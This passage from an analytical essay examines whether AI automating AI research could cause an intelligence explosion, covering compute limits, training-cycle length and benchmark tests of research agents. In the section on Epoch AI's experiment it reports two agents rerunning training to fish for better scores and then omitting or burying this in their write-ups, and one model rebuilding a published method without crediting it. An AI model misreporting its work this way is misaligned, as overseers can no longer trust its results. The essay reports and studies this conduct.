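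Cunningham and Shetty's model fits METR's results well, as well as the large differences between AI models in Prime Intellect's test. It fits Fable 5's long run less well. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. The model leaves out discoveries of this kind because it assumes that the chance of finding one improvement doesn't depend on which others an agent has already found.

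### Do new chips and methods renew the supply?

The best reply to this is that companies keep creating new room for optimisation. They buy new chips, change their model architectures and invent new kinds of training, and each change leaves them with code that nobody has tuned yet.

The utilisation figures support this. Engineers worked on training software from 2019 to 2025, yet the share of peak speed achieved stayed between 30 and 55 percent. According to the comment that collected the figures, most of this work only made up for the extra time that larger clusters lose to communication. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the point and calls it a Red Queen race, in which one has to keep running to stay in the same place. Beam's 21 percent is a sign that a new generation of chips can widen the gap between actual and peak speed again.

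*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares model designs that use only part of the network for each token. One design needed fewer operations than another to reach the same loss over much of the training, but counting the chip time each design used changed the comparison. A company that adopts a more efficient algorithm may therefore have to rework its infrastructure before it gets the full benefit.

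So systems like AlphaEvolve will have plenty of work, but repeating that work doesn't necessarily compound the gains. Suppose a company uses each generation of chips for two years, and each starts at 21 percent of its peak speed. If people take a year to raise that steadily to 42 percent, average utilisation over the two years is about 37 percent. If AI does the same job in two months, the average is about 41 percent. The company gets about 12 percent more training out of each generation of chips, which is useful, but the gain is still 12 percent with the next generation, and most of the growth still comes from the new chips.

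Gains could build on one another without such a limit only if AI moved from tuning code to finding better methods. The speedrun gives some reason to think this doesn't require genius. METR rated each record by how deep its idea was, and the shallow and moderate ones account for a 21-fold speedup out of the total 31-fold. Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person, and METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, much like a typical human record of the same period. One of the systems discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which no one had noticed.

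Many of the shallow human gains, however, came from applying existing methods. Muon, a new optimiser developed during the speedrun, cut the training time by 21 percent on its own, and developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. No agent in these experiments found anything comparable. This is weak evidence that future systems won't, since such ideas are rare among people too and companies have released stronger models since August. Direct tests of whether AI can invent training methods are more relevant to this question than any speedrun.

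The third premise, that developers and their AI systems can repeat such gains many times, therefore holds for infrastructure only as long as new chips and designs keep arriving. For algorithms, it has held for years with people doing the research. We lack evidence that an agent can progress as fast in its second month as in its first without a newer model or new human ideas.

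## Limits from computing power and from the length of a training cycle

Even an AI agent with unlimited ideas would have to test them, which takes chips and time. The supply of computing power limits how many ideas a company can test at once, and the length of a training cycle limits how soon a better model can help with the research. Either limit could hold back the feedback loop, however good the AI agents were at research.

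### Why research needs experiments

To find out whether a change to a training method helps, researchers usually have to train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the results. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so promising changes need further tests on larger models. In METR's test of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments accounted for most of the cost.

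Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing power on final training runs in 2024. It combined press reports about OpenAI's finances with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development that year, including about $500 million on the final runs for models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The $5 billion total is uncertain because it relies on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years.

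The pattern is similar at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use documents the companies published before selling shares to the public. They estimate that final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. Some of the rest paid for generating artificial training data and for models the companies never released, rather than for testing ideas.

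A company may spend heavily on experiments simply because computing power is cheap compared with good researchers, so the spending doesn't prove that research would stall without those experiments. The feedback loop depends on whether a company with far more research labour, but no more chips, could make much faster progress.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose people spend 50 days of a research project planning, programming and analysing, and the experiments take another 50 days to run. If AI researchers did the first part 100 times as fast, the project would take 50.5 days instead of 100. Research would then be about twice as fast, and speeding up the AI researchers further would add almost nothing. Labour and computing power are complements in this case, because more of one is of little use without more of the other.

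If the AI researchers also choose their experiments so well that they need only a tenth as many, the experiments take 5 days, the project takes 5.5, and research is about 18 times as fast. Labour and computing power are partial substitutes in this case, because better-chosen experiments reduce the computing power needed.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A standard formula, which gives labour and computing power equal weight, is:

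pace of research = (½*E*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*E* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, and both start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *E* × *L*. If *E* stays at 1 while labour grows, the pace of research rises as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | no maximum |
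| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no maximum |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |

The first version of the 100-day project corresponds to a σ of 0.5. For any σ below one, the pace of research has a maximum. A loop that runs on AI labour alone must therefore eventually slow down, because extra labour adds less and less while new ideas keep getting harder to find. Before then, research can still speed up considerably. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour makes it ten times as fast when σ is 0.83.

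### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of four companies: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought far more of it per employee. In their model, whenever wages double relative to the price of computing power, computing power per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ.

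The first version of the analysis treats raw computing power as the input to research. It gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The input is the number of such experiments a company can run, which depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10, which is below the theoretical minimum of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

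The same data can support opposite conclusions because the two versions use different prices for computing. A single calculation became much cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Meanwhile, labour's share of research spending fell and computing's rose. When companies spend a growing share on something, they are probably using it to replace something else if its price is falling, but they probably can't do without it if its price is rising.

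If σ is above one, an explosion driven by software alone is possible, provided the return to research is high enough. If σ is below one, such an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

In the borderline case where σ equals one, the return to research, *r*, has to be multiplied by labour's weight in the research process. If that weight is a third, which is roughly researchers' share of the cost of developing leading models, *r* has to exceed 3. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate was 1.2, after a reduction of only a quarter to allow for a fixed supply of experimental compute. Reducing their unadjusted estimate by two thirds instead would leave about 0.5.

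Whitfill and Wu don't consider the matter settled. The first version has better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate drastically, and it should not have changed at all if that version were correct. Both versions rest on fewer than 30 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and the authors compiled many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

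Research compute is the least reliable figure. Without yearly data, the paper assumes that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would cancel out only if the true ratio stayed constant over time. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the second result could be badly wrong.

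The first result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Before this estimate, sceptics had to use values of σ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, cited a study of American manufacturing that found a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital. At that value, even unlimited AI labour would make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson replies to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

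One reply is that such estimates come from a very different situation. In a typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise it by a factor of thousands. Most of the studies also cover short periods, and estimates of σ over longer periods tend to be higher. A factory can't do much with twice as many workers next month, but over several years it can reorganise production around them. AI researchers that think very quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

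The economic data from manufacturing studies also show the effect of adding workers but not of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but talent plainly affects how much a team learns from each experiment.

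A third reply is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that these need more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Davidson points out that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

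This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, but it is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some of that progress came from the larger training runs themselves.

Davidson also finds a maximum speed below ten times today's pace implausible, because unlimited, superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and optimise every part of the process. A maximum of at least ten times today's pace would rule out most of the estimates from other industries. This judgement is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought concedes in its note that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

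Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. Limited computing power would then hardly affect the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### How companies could test the objection

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that we would now learn more from controlled experiments than from further modelling. In one proposal, a company would give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. In another, researchers would test how reliably methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can keep their experiments small. Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how much progress comes from better data, by training models with different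 combinations of old and new data and algorithms.

Checking whether a method works at the frontier can take as much computing power as training a leading model, so very few organisations could do it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest tests that need fewer resources, such as varying the amount of AI labour on a project instead of the number of people. Companies could use even fewer resources by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

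However, a survey about doubling labour would probably reveal little about σ. In the formula above, twice the labour makes research 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.46 times if it is 2. No manager could reliably tell these apart. With 100 times the labour, research is 2, 10 or 30 times as fast for the same values of σ. AI labour is therefore more useful for testing σ, since a company can increase it a hundredfold for a week without hiring anyone.

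### What a faster kernel does for experiments

Experiments run on the same kinds of chips as final training runs and use much of the same code, so a faster kernel speeds up both. If a kernel cuts the computing time of every run by 1 percent, a company can run about 1 percent more experiments without buying more chips. AI-assisted infrastructure speedups therefore loosen the limit that the compute objection relies on.

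Faster experiments help most when labour is already plentiful. In the 100-day project, AI researchers cut the total to 50.5 days, almost all spent waiting for experiments. Doubling the speed of the experiments would cut that to 25.5 days, which no amount of extra labour could do. If labour and the supply of experiments both double, the formula gives twice the pace whatever the value of σ. An AI system that could keep increasing both at the same rate would never face a shortage of experiments.

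Code can't keep getting faster at that rate for long, because chips that already run at 40 percent of their maximum speed can be sped up by at most 2.5 times. The maximum pace of research can rise by the same factor before the limit applies again, from 2 to 5 times today's pace if σ is 0.5, and from 32 to 80 times if σ is 0.83.

There may be more room for improvement in experiments than in final runs. Denain and Wu note that research uses chips less fully, because chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail, and people have to debug the failures. If experiments used only 20 percent of the chips' maximum speed, the possible gain would be fivefold. AI agents could recover part of this by keeping the chips busy day and night, though idle time, too, can be removed only once.

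Algorithmic efficiency has no known ceiling of this kind, but whether improving it allows more useful experiments depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can keep testing ideas on models of the same size, halving the computation each test needs doubles the number of tests they can run. Whitfill and Wu point out that the gain cancels out if the tests have to grow in step with the company's largest runs. The company uses the better algorithm to make those runs more ambitious, so an experiment at, for example, a hundredth of their scale takes as much computing power as before.

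A faster kernel has the same problem. To run more near-frontier experiments with it, the company would have to hold back its largest runs for a while and use the saved computing power for research. This could help in the long run, but the company's next model would be less capable than it might have been.

### When computing power is not fixed

AI systems that do research also need chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two ways these systems can improve. They can become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or they can do more work per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed number of chips must be spread across more tasks. In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough.

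Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed one. The central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of all simulations, in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

However, Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It deliberately leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so 49 percent is closer to the chance of an explosion if neither shortage slows progress.

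The supply of computing power is growing quickly. OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power for all purposes in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

As long as such growth continues, a shortage of experiments may never become severe. But an acceleration that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining, and buying them requires money, electricity and permission to build data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

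### Generation time

More chips would not remove every delay. A company can run a thousand experiments side by side, but it can't build on their results until they finish, and a new model can't help with research until its training is far enough along. Ord argues that the generation time, the length of one pass through the loop, largely determines how explosive the loop can be.

The equations in most models of an intelligence explosion treat progress as continuous, so that every gain immediately speeds up the next one. Real progress comes in steps. Ord shows that when it does, capability reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold. The lengths of all the cycles must add up to a finite time, and capability must grow without bound from cycle to cycle. In symbols, with *T*ₙ as the length of cycle *n* and Δ*A*ₙ as the capability gained in it:

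*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite

The first condition is necessary because each cycle adds only a finite amount of capability. For capability to become infinite by some date, the loop has to complete infinitely many cycles before then.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and run on those same computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on:

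2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and only about a day and a half is left before the end of the fourth year. Solomonoff's series leaves out the growing difficulty of improving chips and the time it takes to build them, but it shows that the infinity comes from having to fit infinitely many further doublings into that day and a half.

Shorter and shorter cycles do not by themselves make capability reach infinity by a finite date. If the cycles last one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length eventually exceeds any number of years, although it takes more than 12,000 cycles to pass ten years. Capability could multiply by an enormous factor in each of these cycles and still be finite at every date. But if the cycles shrink as quickly as Solomonoff's, capability reaches infinity by a finite date even if each cycle adds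 only the same small amount.

Ord distinguishes generation time, the length of one cycle, from doubling time, the time capability takes to double. If each cycle takes one month and capability grows by 10 percent in the first, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third, the doubling time keeps falling. Growth is faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite because each cycle still takes a month.

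### What this means for training

Suppose a company needs three months, or a quarter of a year, to go from one model to the next, and each new model makes the following cycle 1 percent shorter. AlphaEvolve's gain for Gemini was a single reduction of about this size in training time. If such reductions could continue forever, the cycles would add up to 25 years:

0.25 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.25 / 0.01 = 25

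The mathematical condition for an explosion would be met, but nobody would notice anything dramatic for a long time. Halving the length of the training cycle would take 69 cycles, or about twelve and a half years. The cycle would shrink to one day only about 100 days before the end. In those 100 days, the company would have to train new models in hours, then seconds, then ever smaller fractions of a second.

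Any minimum cycle time prevents the company from completing infinitely many cycles in a finite time. If it could never finish a cycle in less than a month, it would reach that limit after nearly 17 years and then complete twelve cycles a year. A minimum of one minute would allow far faster progress, but the number of cycles in any finite period would still be finite.

Faster code alone would reach a minimum training time fairly early. If a three-month cycle consisted entirely of training at 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed, perfect code could shorten it to about 36 days. More efficient algorithms or more chips could shorten the run further, but developers also want to use those gains to train better models. If algorithms become 16 times as efficient, a company can use 16 times as much effective compute in a run of the same length, or four times as much in a quarter of the time.

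Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training a model from scratch takes months but think companies could work around the delay. Davidson examined the delay with a simple spreadsheet model in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, if the first training run takes 100 days, the need to retrain makes an explosion last about three times as long, or more than ten months under all but very extreme assumptions. If it takes 30 days, the explosion lasts about twice as long, or more than seven months.

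On these figures, training time would seriously delay an explosion but not prevent it. An explosion that takes ten months instead of three or four would give people more time to notice it and react, although ten months is still short for writing a law or building a data centre. The model assumes that research would accelerate without retraining, so it can't show whether an explosion is possible.

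Some improvements don't need a new training run. An AI system can rewrite its scaffolding, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds or minutes. Ord expects the gains from such short loops to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Each cycle of improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten each of these cycles considerably, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any of them could become arbitrarily short.

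### A faster exponential, then a plateau

Ord considers it plausible that capability would grow in four phases if generation time has a minimum. At first, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential for a while. Once the cycles are about as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

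The second exponential phase could be very fast. If every cycle doubles efficiency and automation cuts the cycle from six months to one, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold a year instead of fourfold. This assumes that each cycle still doubles efficiency even as improvements get harder to find. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, efficiency would eventually grow only linearly.

The height of the plateau is just as uncertain. Ord lists several limits that could stop an explosion long before it nears the limits of intelligence itself, where discussions often assume it would end. They include the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. A system might also get stuck because of weaknesses in the AI that started the process, so two explosions could end at very different levels.

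Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But growth can be dangerous without approaching infinity. If AI made progress ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, a decade of progress at the human pace would take a year.

Safety research, companies' own deliberations and society's ability to respond would not automatically speed up by the same factor. The gaps between companies would also grow. A rival six months behind the leader would trail by five years of progress at the old pace, which could make it very hard to catch up. If each new model were a much bigger step than the last, people would have less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems before stronger ones arrived.

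For these reasons, Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A steady fall in these times would be an important warning sign, even if benchmark scores still looked normal. It would not prove that an explosion had begun, because that depends on how far the cycles can eventually shrink, which can't be determined from measurements over a limited period.

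## What people still do in AI research

Before a company starts its next training run, people decide what to try, judge the results and agree on what goes into the new model. If those steps don't get faster, they can slow the feedback loop even when chips are plentiful and training is fast.

### From an idea to a working improvement

The tile-size rule that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini is an example of how people and AI can share the work on a single improvement. The table compares that division of work with the one at a leading AI company in 2026, based on what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own research.

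| Step | AlphaEvolve and the Gemini kernel | A leading company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | People | People |
| Define the score | People | Mostly people |
| Propose a change | AI | People and AI |
| Write the code | AI | Mostly AI |
| Run the tests | Software | AI agents, with people stepping in |
| Interpret the results | Software ranks programs by score | People and AI |
| Check the result | Software, with tests that people designed | People and AI |
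| Decide whether to use it | People | People |
| Allocate chips to projects | People | People |

AlphaEvolve handles the middle steps without help, but only if it has a good score to optimize, which can take people a long time to define. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and spent many months refining their goals. They discovered some of the constraints only after the experiments had begun.

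At the companies, people mostly work at the start and end of the research process. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks. In January 2026, the agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of every kind of work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. That fraction would probably be small even if agents did all the planning, since a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

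By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An agent's day may produce much more or much less than a person's, so agents weren't necessarily doing three quarters of the research. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

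### Anthropic's account of its own work

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and they were useful, but they didn't make the next model arrive four years sooner.

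Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a research session. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had pursued a direction that led the work off course. Each Claude model tested was given only the session up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51 percent of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

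The test favours the models, because the company picked moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. In another 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Assuming these rates of 64 and 20 percent held generally, Mythos Preview would beat researchers more than half the time only if over two thirds of their decisions had room for improvement. The rise from 51 to 64 percent, or about 17 more wins out of 129, is more informative because both models faced the same situations.

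Claude has done better when the goal came with a clear score. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: how well can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

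### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip. A model therefore can't do well just by being good at programming. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall.

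The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning existing models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions as the models, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed.

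The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, a model with this multiplier would need about 17 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Choosing experiments better makes research less limited by computing power. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, AI researchers only doubled the pace because they still had to wait 50 days for experiments. If better choices cut the chip time they needed by a factor of 2.3, the experiments would take about 22 days and the project would go 4.5 times as fast.

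It's uncertain how far this applies to leading companies, whose experiments are much larger and often lack a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores.

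The models' speed in reaching a given score also improved much more rapidly than the quality of their final results. That quality, measured against the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known methods, some changed the structure of a known method, and none contained a new component. The experts didn't invent anything either (about 72 percent of their submissions combined known methods), which suggests that the tasks didn't require invention.

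### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI agents could invent a new way to train a model after pretraining. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and had to improve on a strong existing method without internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

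On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15 percent. Sol seems to have copied the method from older ones it had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. The researchers therefore had to check every result themselves, which reduces the labour such agents are supposed to save.

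Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their task was closer to carrying out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't acknowledge the source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty.

In TasteVal, by contrast, the best model beat the experts. The results differ largely because the models had to beat different kinds of human work. In TasteVal, they had to beat the best of a few attempts by people with 40 hours of chip time, and combining known methods was enough. In Epoch AI's test, they had to beat a published invention, and most human attempts to invent a training method presumably never get that far. It would help to know how many research teams could have matched SDPO with the same 3,000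 GPU-hours.

The tests also measure different things. TasteVal's multiplier depends on how quickly a model reaches a given score, and far exceeding the expert's best score adds little to it, whereas Epoch AI measured the size of the improvement. TasteVal's separate coding assistant doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code.

The newer models in TasteVal cannot be the whole explanation either, because Fable 5.1 took part in both tests. It had a multiplier of about 1.7 in TasteVal, although the uncertainty was large. In the other test it failed to match SDPO, even though it probably knew the method. A model can evidently choose efficiently among known techniques and still be poor at developing a new one.

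### Research without a score

Much research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was designed for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for chips, and full access to the web. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

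The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, but they gave up on promising ideas too early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal of that kind could, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

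The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections, and their own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They needed to rethink the research, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Unlike in Epoch AI's test, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their experiments. This may be partly because the agents had no single score they could raise with a lucky rerun.

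Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team saw nearly all the same failures when it repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. Companies have since released stronger models, but nobody has published a similar test of them.

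How much these failures matter depends on how much AI progress requires open-ended research. Anthropic argues that big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to rapidly improve efficiency and other things that are easy to measure, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress.

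The historical evidence partly supports both views. Shallow and moderately deep ideas supplied most of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed 352-fold of a 3,360-fold efficiency gain to the transformer, almost three quarters of the total on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, routine work could produce most of a company's monthly progress even if one invention accounts for most of its progress over a decade.

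### If a tenth of the work stays at human speed

Amdahl's law, which explains why a much faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1 percent, also applies to research. Suppose AI now does nine tenths of the work people used to do, and people do the remaining tenth at their old speed. Even if the AI's part took no time, the people's part would still take a tenth of the original time, so research could go at most ten times as fast.

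| Share of work that stays at human speed | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast | AI does the rest instantly |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 20% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

This is why Anthropic's eightfold increase in code doesn't imply an eightfold increase in research. If writing code had taken 40 percent of research time, writing it eight times as fast would make research only about 1.5 times as fast overall. The table also shows how much the maximum speedup depends on the last few tasks people do. Cutting the human share from 50 to 20 percent raises the maximum from 2 to 5 times, while cutting it from 10 to 1 percent raises it from 10 to 100 times.

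A common reply is that companies can move people to the steps that limit progress. Suppose a laboratory has 90 people who write code and run experiments and 10 who choose the experiments and check the results, and everyone is fully occupied. AI takes over all the work of the 90. If none of them can choose or check experiments, the laboratory's output doesn't rise, because the other 10 have no time for more. If all 90 switch to that work and do it as well as the 10, output rises tenfold.

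A company therefore reaches the limit in the table by moving people. To go beyond it without hiring, the company has to reduce the human time each result requires. If AI screened the results and halved the work of choosing and checking, the same 100 people could produce 20 times the original output.

Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so it helps but can't yet replace careful human review.

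People may get harder to replace as the work that remains becomes more difficult. A researcher who once spent an hour a day deciding what to do and seven hours doing it can't necessarily make good decisions for all eight. Some decisions also have to wait for earlier ones, so adding people doesn't speed them up.

### Necessity and choice

Some people remain in the process because AI would do their part worse. The tests described above suggest this is still true of choosing open-ended research questions, knowing when to abandon an approach, and checking reports from agents that exaggerate. Better models could take over these tasks, but until then a company can't simply decide to remove the people who do them.

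Other people remain because the company or the public wants a person to be responsible. An AI system might be able to decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, but a company may still require a person's approval. Such requirements can last long after AI is able to do the work, but a company can also drop them suddenly if it falls behind its competitors.

A person who reviews code may be there both to find errors that the AI reviewer misses and to make sure that no system can change the company's software without permission. As AI reviewers improve, the first reason gets weaker, but the second may get stronger because the systems that people oversee are more capable.

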